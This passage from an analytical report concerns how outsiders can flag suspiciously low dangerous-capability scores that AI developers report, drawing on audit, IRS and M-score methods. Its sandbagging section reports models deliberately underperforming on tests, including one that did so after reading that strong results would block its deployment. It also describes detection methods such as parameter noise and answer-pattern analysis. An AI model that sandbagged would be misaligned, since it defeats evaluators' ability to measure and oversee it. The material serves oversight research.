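Time limits and grading can change too. For Opus 5, Anthropic raised the time limit on ExploitBench from 5 hours to 12 so that models working at high effort would not run out of time. On ExploitGym, each model judged whether its own exploits used the intended flaw, so a model that judged more strictly would get a lower score for the same work.

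Some published figures are probably just mistakes. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Opus 4.8 caused a memory error in 61.5% of OSS-Fuzz targets, but in July it reported 38.5%. The two add up to 100%, so one of them is probably the share of targets on which the model failed. If an outsider used the wrong figure in a reference set, that model's score would be off by 23 points.

Corrected grading usually matters less. After releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic found 11 answers on BrowseComp, a web research test, that the model had reached in unintended ways. When Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those questions, the model still answered 8 correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

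Removing badly designed questions can have a bigger effect. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer earns 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore made an 868-question version without the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. A model's score on that version could look suspiciously low next to a prediction based on the full benchmark.

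A developer can resolve most of these questions by publishing a result for each task. Outsiders can then recalculate every model's score using only the tasks that all the models attempted.

### Sandbagging

Sandbagging can happen without the developer being at fault or even knowing about it, though it is not a benign cause of a low score. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) tested such a case with Mistral Large, a 120-billion-parameter model. The model had instructions to do as well as possible on a set of mathematics questions. While looking for the questions, it came across a note that its developers would not deploy it if it did too well. It then underperformed, although nobody had told it to.

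A model that deliberately underperformed only on tests of dangerous capabilities would keep its normal general scores. Its dangerous capability score would therefore fall below the score predicted from its general capabilities, just as it would if the developer had filtered the training data. Distinguishing between these two explanations requires further tests on the model.

Tice and colleagues add random noise to a model's parameters to detect sandbagging. Noise normally makes a model worse, but in a sandbagging model it may disrupt the underperformance before it destroys the underlying ability, so the score goes up. They tried about 100 noise levels with five random draws, then divided the best score with noise by the score without it. For Mistral-7B on WMDP, this ratio was 1.05 when the model answered normally and 2.48 when it was prompted to fail. A simple classifier using the ratio was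 right 96.2% of the time on models outside its training data. The method should have little effect on a model with filtered training data, because such a model has no hidden knowledge to reveal.

The difference was less clear in some cases, such as Llama-3-8B on WMDP, where the ratios were 1.07 and 1.18. Most of the models were also small, and the researchers had usually instructed or trained them to underperform, so the method may work less well on a large model that learned to sandbag by itself. Testers need permission to alter the parameters, though not to see them. They also need to run the whole test around 500 times, which is cheap for a short quiz but would cost about $500,000 for 100 hacking tasks at $10 per attempt.

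Retraining is another option. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few high-quality examples restored abilities that researchers had hidden behind a password. They warn that retraining requires suitable examples for each subject and may fail if the sandbagging arose naturally during training.

The pattern of wrong answers can also provide evidence without access to the parameters. Psychologists sometimes detect faked memory loss when a person scores worse than guessing would, which suggests the person knows the right answers and avoids them. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried this on three small models, using questions with ten options. When told to underperform, none scored below the 10% chance level in any of four subjects, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

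The instruction had little effect on two of the models. The third, Llama-3-8B, chose option E or F 58% of the time, wherever the correct answer was. On physics questions where the answer was E, its accuracy rose by almost 33 points. A developer could publish how often its model chose each option without revealing any dangerous questions. An unusual preference for certain positions would be reason to investigate, although honest models also have some position bias.

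Developers can also search test transcripts, as Anthropic did for Opus 5. For Mythos 5, Anthropic had Mythos Preview grade 2,440 transcripts from tests in AI research, biology and hacking. A researcher then reviewed the nine that scored highest for signs of sandbagging or other concerns. In two, the helpful-only version intended to hold back on designing DNA fragments that would evade safety screening. In six, it considered refusing but decided to try properly. In the ninth, the model declined to game a benchmark.

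Anthropic saw no concerning sandbagging by the final model and thought the hesitation probably had little effect. But the two cases of holding back came from a version that Anthropic had made specifically to avoid refusals, so removing refusals doesn't guarantee full effort.

### Telling the causes apart

The table shows the pattern of scores that each cause should produce across related tests. Several causes can lower the same score, so one confirmed cause may explain only part of a shortfall.

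| Cause | Expected pattern across related tests | Check that would help to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Low where the model needs the missing knowledge, normal where the prompt supplies it | Put the relevant text in the prompt, and measure how slowly retraining restores the knowledge |
| Deliberately weakened skill | Low on tests of that skill, near normal on related work such as programming | Compare versions from before and after the weakening |
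| Active safeguards | Low wherever the classifiers intervene, including on some harmless tasks in the same field | Rerun with safeguards and refusals removed, and count blocked attempts |
| Specialisation | Uneven within the field, and also low on harmless tests of the weaker skill | Run harmless tests of the same skill |
| Changed test or grading | Low on one test, normal on similar ones | Compare models on shared tasks with the same scoring |
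| Weak tools or a small budget | Lowest on long tasks | Rerun with better tools and more tokens |
| Sandbagging | Low on tests that look dangerous, normal on harmless tests of the same skill | Add noise to the parameters, retrain on correct answers, and examine answer patterns and transcripts |

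## DeepSeek V4 and the choice between developers' and independent scores

A report can look anomalous because the general capability score used for the prediction is wrong. In spring 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published test results showing that its open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested the model that spring and found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The frontier advances by about 14 ECI points a year, so the six-month difference between the two estimates amounts to roughly 7 points.

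### CAISI's scale and its margins of error

CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using σ(θ − δ), a simpler relative of the ECI's formula, where θ is a model's ability and δ is a task's difficulty. Unlike the ECI's formula, it uses one slope for all tasks. CAISI also gave the five fields equal weight, so the three mathematics benchmarks together count as much as the single abstract reasoning benchmark.

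CAISI rates models' ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10. DeepSeek V4 is rated 800 and Opus 4.6 is rated 999, so Opus 4.6's odds are 10^(199/400) ≈ 3.1 times DeepSeek V4's. Opus 4.6 should therefore solve about 76% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving, and GPT-5.5, rated 1,260, should solve about 93%.

The 95% margins are ±28 points for DeepSeek V4 and ±27 for Opus 4.6. If the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(28² + 27²) ≈ 39 points, well below the 199-point gap between the two models. GPT-5.4 mini, at 749 ± 46, is too close to DeepSeek V4 to rank one above the other.

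These margins look small compared with the disagreement with DeepSeek. GPT-5.5 came out about 8 months after GPT-5 and has a rating 460 points above DeepSeek V4's, which suggests that the best models gained very roughly 57 points a month. At that rate, a margin of 28 points equals about two weeks of progress, whereas the choice of benchmarks changed the estimate by six months.

### Different tests, not false scores

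The two estimates differ mainly because CAISI included tests that DeepSeek left out of its report. CAISI did not find that DeepSeek had misreported anything. It reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to make sure it had set the model up correctly.

| Benchmark | Are the tasks public? | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
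| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 92% | 97% | +5 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 94% | 96% | +2 |
| FrontierScience | Yes | 72% | 74% | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 95% | 96% | +1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 91% | 90% | −1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Yes | 79% | 74% | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 46% | 32% | −14 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 60% | 44% | −16 |
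| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | No | 63% | 46% | −17 |

DeepSeek V4 fell furthest behind on the two tests with non-public tasks. Contamination (test questions or answers leaking into training data) or tuning towards well-known benchmarks would produce that pattern. But the model was almost as far behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which uses public challenges. In December 2025, CAISI had found a similar weakness on public tests in Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 89.3% on the academic questions of MMLU-Pro, close to GPT-5's 89.8%, but solved only 40.0% of Cybench's hacking exercises, compared with GPT-5's 73.5%. These models therefore seem weaker at long practical tasks than at exam questions, though contamination may also play a part.

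A general score made mostly of exam questions would predict too high a hacking score for a model like V4. An outsider who accepted DeepSeek's results and treated V4 as the equal of Opus 4.6 would predict a score of 46% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, and V4's actual 32% would look 14 points too low. CAISI ran that test itself, so careless testing by DeepSeek can't explain the gap. GPT-5.4 mini, which CAISI rates close to V4 overall, also scored 32%, so V4's score is about what CAISI's overall ratings would predict.

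That comparison is partly circular, because the hacking test makes up a fifth of the overall rating. CAISI also ran V4 on only some of the hacking tasks and used its statistical model to estimate the full score.

### The objection that a US agency chose the tests

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's chart shows the gap between American and Chinese models widening, while an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis shows it staying roughly constant.

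CAISI replies in its report that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. This rules out dropping tests after seeing the results, but an agency could still commit to a set it expected to favour American models. Two details count against deliberate bias. The ARC Prize Foundation, not CAISI, wrote the test on which V4 fell furthest behind, and V4 beat Opus 4.6 on three mathematics sets that CAISI put together itself. The equal weighting of fields is harder to judge, since nobody knows how much abstract reasoning should count in a measure of general ability. Outsiders also can't inspect PortBench's tasks to check whether they are fair.

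If CAISI's tests did favour American models, the check would flag American companies more often, because their general scores would be too high and would raise their predicted dangerous capability scores. Chinese companies would get lower predictions and fewer flags.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its overall ability equal to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 ± 4.5% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 ± 4.0%. These margins are standard errors, and the 19-point gap is more than three times its own standard error of 6 points.

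PortBench is the only non-public benchmark among the nine with results in that assessment, and ARC-AGI-2 is no longer one of the nine. Ratings from the two CAISI reports therefore don't measure quite the same thing, and an outsider shouldn't mix them in one reference set.

Z.ai published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2 for outsiders to check. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking. Opus 4.6 is two months newer than GPT-5.2, so GLM-5.2 was slightly better at hacking than expected from its general ability.

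Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, may be the opposite case. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement, none of them on hacking, biology or chemistry. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35. It was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier on Artificial Analysis's index, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI that scaling01 calculated from Epoch AI's and Moonshot's results. A week after the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability. K3 scored 32.2%, while top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Shen doesn't name the American models, so it is hard to tell how much of that gap K3's lower general ability would predict.

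### What an error in the general score does

In the invented example from the first section, the new model's true index is 152, and each index point adds 2 percentage points to the predicted score. The table shows what happens to a flag if the index is too high or too low by 7 points, which is about the size of the disagreement over DeepSeek V4.

| Index used | Predicted score | 95% interval | Sound report of 55% | Under-elicited report of 35% |
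|---|---|---|---|---|
| 159 (inflated) | 74% | 58–90% | Flagged: false alarm | Flagged |
| 152 (correct) | 60% | 45–75% | Not flagged | Flagged |
| 145 (understated) | 46% | 32–60% | Not flagged | Not flagged: miss |

The 7-point error moves the prediction by 14 percentage points, almost half the width of the interval. Such an error distorts the prediction when it affects only the new model. If every model's index were 7 points too high, the fitted line would shift by the same amount and the predictions would stay the same. An outsider should therefore take all the general scores from one source, and avoid comparing a new model's self-reported results with independent results for older ones.

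Developers usually want high general scores, so the figures they report will cause false alarms more often than misses. Contamination has the same effect, and an independent rerun doesn't remove it. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, and OpenAI found at least 82 of them faulty. As *How good is Mythos?* notes, a model that solved none of those 82 and all the others would score 83.6%, yet Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. Memorised solutions could explain how it solved so many faulty problems, although Anthropic concluded that memorisation was not the main reason for its gains. Mythos Preview still scored 89.6% when CAISI ran its own version of the test.

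Independent testers can also understate a model's general ability. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. Safeguards can have a larger effect. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, and that Opus 4.8 took over partway through. Artificial Analysis counted such replacement answers in its scores. Vals AI, another testing company, published results both with the replacement answers and with refusals counted as failures. Either kind of score would understate the underlying model's general ability.

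### Anthropic's internal index

A developer can measure general ability with far more tests than outsiders can. Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, introduced in the Mythos Preview system card, uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To get error bars, Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results.

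Anthropic measures acceleration with a slope ratio. It fits one straight line to its best models' index values before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year, a ratio of 1.86. Across the three breakpoints Anthropic tried, the ratio was as high as 4.3. It varies this much because few models fall after any of the breakpoints.

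For flagging, the uncertainty in a single model's index matters more than the slope. Anthropic gives Claude Opus 5 an index of 162.1, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3. In the invented example, an uncertainty of about 4.7 index points either way would add 9.3 percentage points of uncertainty to the prediction. Combined with the original margin of 15 points, this gives a margin of √(15² + 9.3²) ≈ 18 points, unless the scatter of the reference models already includes errors of this size. The index is uncertain for the strongest models because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure them precisely. The intervals have not narrowed for newer models. In September 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 an index of 161.98, with an interval from 158.20 to 169.00.

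The internal index has advantages. Other companies can't train their models on Anthropic's private benchmarks, and Anthropic can calculate the index before releasing a model. But Anthropic's researchers follow those benchmarks while developing its models, so the index may give extra weight to the abilities they work on most. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty, and found that another reasonable choice could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

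Outsiders can repeat the method on public scores, but they can't reproduce Anthropic's numbers because they don't have its internal benchmarks or the results on them, and because Anthropic refits the whole index whenever it adds models. Few tests and models link its internal data to the public data, so Anthropic warns against comparing its values with Epoch AI's. Opus 4.6, for example, scores 155.2 on the public index and about 152.5 on Anthropic's.

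*How good is Mythos?* shows how much the choice of index can matter. Anthropic's index put Mythos Preview 5 to 7 months ahead of the trend, while a calculation from public scores put it about 1 month ahead (range: 1 month behind to 3.7 months ahead). Replacing SWE-bench Verified with the newer SWE-bench Pro and adding a few other tests raised the public estimate to 2 months. The choice of benchmarks explains only part of the difference, because Anthropic's trend line covers its own models and the public one covers every developer's.

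Anthropic could make its index more useful for checking reports by publishing a version without any dangerous capability tests and letting an outside auditor recalculate it. Outsiders currently can't tell how much a low hacking score has lowered the index that is supposed to predict it.

### Choosing a source

Each source of general scores has a different weakness.

| Source | Coverage | Cost to outsiders | Speed | Openness to manipulation |
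|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own report | The developer's choice: 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3 | Almost none | Day of release | High: the developer picks the tests, settings and model version |
| Independent run of public tests | Broad, and the same for every available model | The cost of running the model | About 1 to 3 weeks in CAISI's recent cases | Medium: developers can tune towards the tests, and answers can leak |
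| Independent run of private tests | Narrow: two of CAISI's nine benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 | The cost of running the model, plus writing and guarding the test | Similar once the test exists | Low for developers, but outsiders must trust the tester |

Running the models can be cheap. CAISI's hacking benchmark has 285 tasks, and at DeepSeek's listed prices, one attempt at each under CAISI's token limit would cost at most about $2,000. Private tests are expensive mainly because somebody has to write them, keep them secret and replace them when models reach the maximum score.

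A sensible default for the general capability score would be a broad index of independently run public tests, with a few private tests to check whether the index is inflated. Outsiders could also calculate the prediction twice, once from the developer's general scores and once from independent ones. If the reported dangerous capability score is below both prediction intervals, the choice of general score doesn't explain the shortfall. If it is below only the interval based on the developer's scores, outsiders should first settle how capable the model is, then ask how it was tested.

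### When a developer lowers both scores

A developer could avoid a flag by lowering the general score as well as the dangerous one. In the invented example, suppose careful testing of the new model would produce 60%, but the developer reports 40%. With the correct index of 152, the interval starts at 45%, so the report is flagged. If the developer also reports general results that lower the index by 5 points, the predicted score falls to 50% and the interval runs from about 36% to 64%, so the 40% is not flagged.

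This would hurt the developer commercially, because five index points represent about four months of progress at the frontier, and the model it was advertising would look that far out of date. The developer could reduce the damage by leaving out only the general tests that best predict hacking, such as long programming tasks, while publishing excellent results in mathematics and science. Choosing in advance which general tests the index must include would prevent this, provided that whoever runs the check asks for any missing results.

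Independent testing makes it much harder to understate the index of a model on general sale, because the developer would have to make the model worse for its customers too. But if a developer restricts a model to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, outsiders depend on the developer for both scores unless it gives an independent tester access. The tester could start with private tests of general ability, which involve no hazardous material and would be enough to show whether the developer had understated the model's index.

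## How financial auditors and tax authorities flag unexpected figures

Companies and taxpayers also report figures about themselves, and they often have reasons to distort them. For decades, auditors have compared such figures with predictions, following written standards for handling any that differ from what was predicted. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses a formula fitted to past audits to choose tax returns for examination. Both have far more practice at checking self-reported figures than anyone checking AI developers' reports.

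### From an expected figure to an explanation

Auditors call these comparisons analytical procedures. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditing listed companies, and PCAOB's *AS 2305* covers analytical procedures that auditors use as direct evidence about a figure. It assumes that plausible relationships, such as the one between a shop's floor space and its sales, continue unless something known has changed. Many other countries use versions of International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 520. The steps in FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 520* (2009), a version from Britain's Financial Reporting Council, are similar:

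1. Choose a relationship that suits the figure in question.
2. Check that the data behind the prediction are reliable.
3. Calculate the expected figure, and judge whether it is precise enough to reveal an error that would matter.
4. Decide how large a difference to accept without further investigation.
5. If the difference is larger, ask management to explain it and look for evidence that supports the answer.
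6. If the explanation is missing or inadequate, test the figure in other ways.

For the second step, the PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether the data came from outside the company, or at least from staff independent of those responsible for the figure. The FRC adds that a budget is more useful if it records what managers expected rather than what they hoped for. The choice between developers' own general scores and independent ones, described in the previous section, raises the same problem.

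The PCAOB's *Substantive Analytical Procedures* describes a stricter standard, proposed in June 2024, that would bar auditors from basing the expected figure on the company's own figure, a practice known as circular auditing. A general capability index that includes the target test has the same flaw. The proposal probably won't take effect soon, because the board's new leaders dropped nearly all pending rule-writing projects in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026).

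### A payroll example

The FRC gives payroll as a case where even a simple prediction can work well. In an invented example, a company employs 250 warehouse workers at $28,000 a year, 120 drivers at $34,000 and 30 managers at $62,000. Everyone gets a 3% rise on July 1, which adds 1.5% to the cost of the full year. The expected payroll is

(250 × 28,000 + 120 × 34,000 + 30 × 62,000) × 1.015 ≈ $13.13 million.

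Before looking at the company's figure, the auditor decides to accept a difference of up to $250,000. The company has recorded $13.72 million, about $586,000 more than expected, so the auditor asks why. Management says it hired 40 temporary warehouse workers from July to December. At the new pay rate they would have cost about $577,000, which would explain almost the whole difference.

That answer fits the numbers, but the auditor still has to corroborate it, for instance by checking contracts, time sheets and bank payments. If the records show only 20 temporary workers, about $298,000 remains unexplained. This is still over the limit, so the auditor has to consider whether someone has been paying employees who don't exist.

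The accepted difference is only about 2% of the expected payroll, because headcount and pay rates almost fully determine the total. In the first section's worked example, the margin was 15 percentage points on a predicted test score of 60%, or a quarter of the prediction. The PCAOB notes that a significant difference is more likely to reflect a misstatement when the expectation is more precise. By that reasoning, a payroll difference is much stronger evidence of a problem than a low AI test score.

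### How often the procedures find errors

Swan (2001) reports in *The Auditor's Application of Analytical Procedures* that auditors have consistently said since 1982 that analytical procedures give the first sign of more than 40% of the errors they find. One large accounting firm proposed 368 corrections after 186 audits. Three inexpensive methods first revealed about half of the errors: analytical procedures, questions to the client, and expectations based on the previous year's errors.

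These percentages cover only errors that the auditors eventually found, so they don't show how many errors escaped every test or how often auditors investigated a difference and found nothing wrong. Researchers can measure both by planting errors of known size in simulated accounts. Swan did this with data modelled on the accounts of British government agencies, comparing regressions on monthly figures with simpler rules, such as expecting this year's figure to equal the average of earlier years. Some procedures often gave false signals. Swan concludes that analytical procedures may be cheap but are ineffective in certain circumstances, and quotes earlier researchers who found them better at spotting errors than at showing that there were none.

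Law and Willett, in *The Ability of Analytic Review Procedures to Signal Transaction Errors*, also used simulations, and counted both false alarms and missed errors. Noisier data made the procedures less accurate, but modelling the underlying business in more detail seemed to make up for this. Contrary to earlier findings, some predictions of annual figures did better than the matching monthly ones. The PCAOB says in its standard that monthly figures will generally be more effective than annual ones, so practitioners' untested rules of thumb about which predictions work best may be wrong. Researchers could run a similar test for AI reports by deliberately evaluating some models badly and counting how many of the low scores are flagged.

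Deception is harder to catch than a mistake. The PCAOB warns that managers can override a company's controls and adjust its accounts so that the relationships between figures look normal. It therefore considers substantive analytical procedures poorly suited to detecting fraud on their own. A developer that understated both its general and its dangerous capability scores would defeat the prediction method in the same way.

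Other audit work doesn't find much fraud either. *Detecting Fraud with Analytical Procedures* (Veno, 2025) cites a survey in which external auditors were the first to detect only 3% of occupational fraud cases, while 5% came to light by accident. The cases may include frauds at companies that had no external audit and thefts too small to matter to the accounts, so the 3% isn't a detection rate for audits. But it is a reason not to treat an audit without flags as evidence of honesty.

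### How the IRS chooses returns

The IRS has many more filings to check than any auditor and can examine only a small share of them closely. It scores individual tax returns with a discriminant function (DIF). In 1999 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, described DIF as an automated system that scores returns by how likely an audit is to find errors and change the tax.

Statisticians fit a discriminant function using tax returns that have already been audited. They divide the returns into those that needed a substantial change and those that didn't, then choose a weight for each item on the return so that the weighted totals separate the two groups as well as possible. They can then use the weights to score unaudited returns. The IRS keeps its formula secret, which makes it harder for taxpayers to adjust a return until it scores well.

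IRS staff screen the highest-scoring returns to decide which ones to audit and which items most need checking. A person can see that a large deduction has an ordinary explanation, even if the deduction raised the return's score. The IRS can also choose returns for other reasons, such as referrals from other agencies, if it can show that these returns have greater audit potential than those chosen by score.

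The formula's data come from audits done for research. Asian Journal's *How the IRS scores your income tax returns for audit* describes the National Research Program, which used a stratified sample of about 50,000 individual audits. In a stratified sample, researchers divide the returns into groups, for instance by income, and choose some at random from each. They can audit a larger share of an unusual group, then give each of its returns less weight when estimating the error rate across all returns.

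If the IRS fitted its formula only to returns it already considered suspicious, it would learn little about the rest. For example, if examiners had always concentrated on restaurants and ignored dentists, the records would contain many restaurant errors and no dentist errors, and a formula fitted to them would keep selecting restaurants. Auditing dentists at random could reveal the errors the formula misses.

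The share of audits that end without any change to the tax is the IRS's closest measure of wasted flags, but it is imperfect because an examiner may miss a real problem. It also covers only audited returns, so it can't show how many incorrect returns had low scores.

An agency can keep using a score even when other methods find more. TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS, looked at 1,142 audited returns with combined losses of at least $100,000. The audits led to an average assessment of $53,183, higher than the average for seven of the ten field audit strategies in the IRS division for small businesses and the self-employed. TIGTA also found that the division's special projects on such returns had been more productive than choosing returns by score, yet the division still chose most of its returns by score. These results are a reason for an agency to keep comparing its scoring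 formula with alternatives, though they don't prove that the formula was worse at finding errors, because a few very large assessments can raise an average.

### The M-score, a formula for outsiders

Auditors and the IRS can ask for private records, but an investor usually sees only a company's published accounts, much as an outsider sees only an AI developer's published scores. *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation* (Beneish, 1999) presents a formula, now known as the M-score, that needs only published accounts. It starts at −4.84 and adds eight measures, each multiplied by a weight. Seven of them compare two successive years and equal 1 if nothing has changed.

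| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Money owed by customers relative to sales, this year divided by last year | 0.920 |
| Gross profit margin, last year divided by this year | 0.528 |
| Share of assets that are neither current assets nor property and equipment, this year divided by last year | 0.404 |
| Sales, this year divided by last year | 0.892 |
| Rate of depreciation, last year divided by this year | 0.115 |
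| Selling and administrative costs relative to sales, this year divided by last year | −0.172 |
| Debt relative to assets, this year divided by last year | −0.327 |
| Accruals (roughly, profit not yet received in cash) divided by total assets | 4.679 |

If nothing has changed and accruals are zero, a company scores −2.48. If its sales then grow by 30% and the money customers owe, relative to sales, rises by half, these changes add 0.27 and 0.46 respectively, bringing the score to −1.75. That is just above the usual cut-off of −1.78, so the formula flags the company. The company may have invented some of its sales, or it may have grown fast by giving customers longer to pay.

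The cut-off depends on how much each kind of mistake costs an investor. As CFA Institute (2013) explains, Beneish estimated that manipulators lose about 40% of their value in the quarter when they are discovered, while innocent companies earn about 2% in a quarter. Holding a manipulator is about 20 times as costly as wrongly avoiding an innocent company. At that ratio, an investor should avoid any company whose probability of manipulation is above 1/21, or 4.8%. At a ratio of 30, the limit is 1/31, or 3.2%. A score of −1.78 corresponds to an estimated probability of about 3.8%, so a flagged company may well be innocent.

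Beneish tested the formula on companies he had not used to fit it. It missed 12 of the 24 manipulators (50%) and wrongly flagged about 45 of the 624 other companies (7.2%). With so few manipulators, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The test also counted only exposed companies as manipulators, so a few of the apparent false alarms may have been companies manipulating their accounts undetected.

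Manipulators are probably rarer among companies in general than in the test group. If 10 companies in 1,000 were manipulators, the same rates would produce 5 correct flags and about 71 false ones. Some of the falsely flagged companies probably stretch the accounting rules without breaking them, and CFA Institute argues that most do, but the fast-growing company in the example could be flagged without having stretched any rule.

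Beneish later helped compare seven fraud prediction models. The Kelley School of Business reports that the newer ones nearly doubled the M-score's success rate but raised many more false alarms. With the costs of both missed fraud and false alarms included, the M-score was the most economically viable model for investors. A regulator might choose a different model, because questioning an honest company costs the regulator much less than selling a good investment costs an investor.

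### How AI reports compare

A check on AI reports would have fewer cases to learn from than any of these methods, and almost no cases where anyone has established whether the reported score was sound.

| | Company audit | IRS scoring | M-score | Check on AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Earlier years of the same company, and similar companies | About 50,000 research audits in one programme | 74 manipulators and 2,332 other companies | Often fewer than 20 comparable models |
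| Known outcomes | Errors that other audit tests found | Results of research audits, including randomly chosen ones | Manipulators that somebody exposed | Very few thorough retests |
| Access to records | Accounts, contracts, bank records and staff | The return, and supporting records during an audit | Published accounts | Published scores, and the model itself if it is on sale |
| Power to get answers | Can refuse to give a clean opinion | Can demand records and charge more tax | None | None for outsiders, but legal powers for some regulators |

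A tester with access to an AI model can repeat a capability test, whereas an auditor can't run last year's business again to see whether it produces the same profit. A retest with better tools could settle some questions that would remain a matter of judgement in an audit.

The lack of known outcomes is the most serious gap. Flagging a score requires only a reference set, but checking whether the flags are right requires models that somebody has retested thoroughly. OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss is one of the few examples, and OpenAI chose that model itself. A regulator or group of testers could fill the gap as the IRS does, by choosing some reports at random and retesting the models they cover.

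### Choosing reports for retesting at random

Under such a scheme, independent testers would pick new reports at random and retest the models with strong elicitation, whether or not the reported scores had been flagged. Retesting only flagged reports would show how many flags were right, but random retests would also find poorly tested models that had not been flagged, which would let the testers estimate how common poor testing is. Developers would have a reason to test every model carefully, since they couldn't tell in advance which ones would be retested.

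A stratified sample could concentrate on the most important models. Suppose developers publish 40 reports in a year, and 4 concern models close to a threshold for stronger safeguards. Testers retest the models in all 4, plus those in 6 reports chosen at random from the other 36. They find poor testing behind 2 reports in the first group and 1 in the second. Each of the 6 randomly chosen reports represents 6 reports, so an estimated 2 + 1 × 6 = 8 of the 40 reports, or 20%, rest on poor testing. The raw share, 3 of 10, would overstate the rate.

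Ten retests would give only a rough estimate. If testers chose ten reports at random from a large number and found nothing wrong, the true share of poor reports could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, because 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. Thirty clean retests would lower that limit to about 10%. Collecting enough results might therefore take several years, while models and test methods kept changing. Testers would also need access to models that developers had not released publicly, and a larger elicitation budget than is usual now.

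### Fixing the difference in advance

Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors should consider how large a difference from the expected figure is acceptable when they plan the test. An auditor who waited until after the test could decide that an awkward difference was acceptable. Someone checking an AI developer's scores could also choose a limit to suit the result they wanted. If a score were 12 points below the prediction, a critic of the developer might choose a limit of 10 points, which would flag the score, while a supporter might choose 15, which would not.

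Auditors don't always follow the rule. PCAOB chair Erica Williams said in June 2024 that inspectors had seen auditors set no limit or use an expected figure that wasn't precise enough, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Looks to Clarify Auditing Rules on Substantive Analytical Procedures*. The PCAOB's 2024 proposal included a maximum limit. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, asked the board to remove it in its *Comment Letter* (2024).

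The international standard may soon have such a maximum. In August, the board that writes the international auditing standards began a consultation on a revised ISA 520 (IAASB, 2026). The Australian standards board's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (AUASB, 2026) explains that the accepted difference could not exceed performance materiality. Auditors set this amount below the error that would matter to readers of the accounts, because several small errors can add up. They would have to investigate any larger difference to determine whether a misstatement exists.

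Auditors start from the size of error that would matter, while a prediction interval is based on how widely honestly reported scores vary. A check on AI reports needs both. Suppose a shortfall of 10 percentage points could change which safeguards a model needs, but the prediction interval extends 15 points either side of the prediction. A 12-point shortfall would matter but would not be flagged. An auditor would consider this prediction too imprecise to rely on and would test the figure another way. Lowering the flagging threshold to 10 points would catch more poor reports but also raise more false alarms.

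Under the FRC's version of ISA 520, the accepted difference also falls as the assessed risk rises. Outsiders could similarly set a tighter limit for a model close to a safeguard threshold than for one far below it. They would need to fix that limit, the reference set, the index version and the rule for refusals before seeing the dangerous capability score.

Limits can also keep the number of flags manageable. *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing* (Svanberg, 2025) proposes a threshold that lets internal auditors control how many exceptions they receive from software that reviews every transaction. Investigators could probably follow up every flag from a few dozen AI reports a year, so they could base the limit on accuracy rather than workload.

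### What the European Commission can demand

An outsider who flags an AI developer's score can ask for an explanation but, unlike an auditor, can't insist on one. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Its powers match the later steps of an audit fairly closely.

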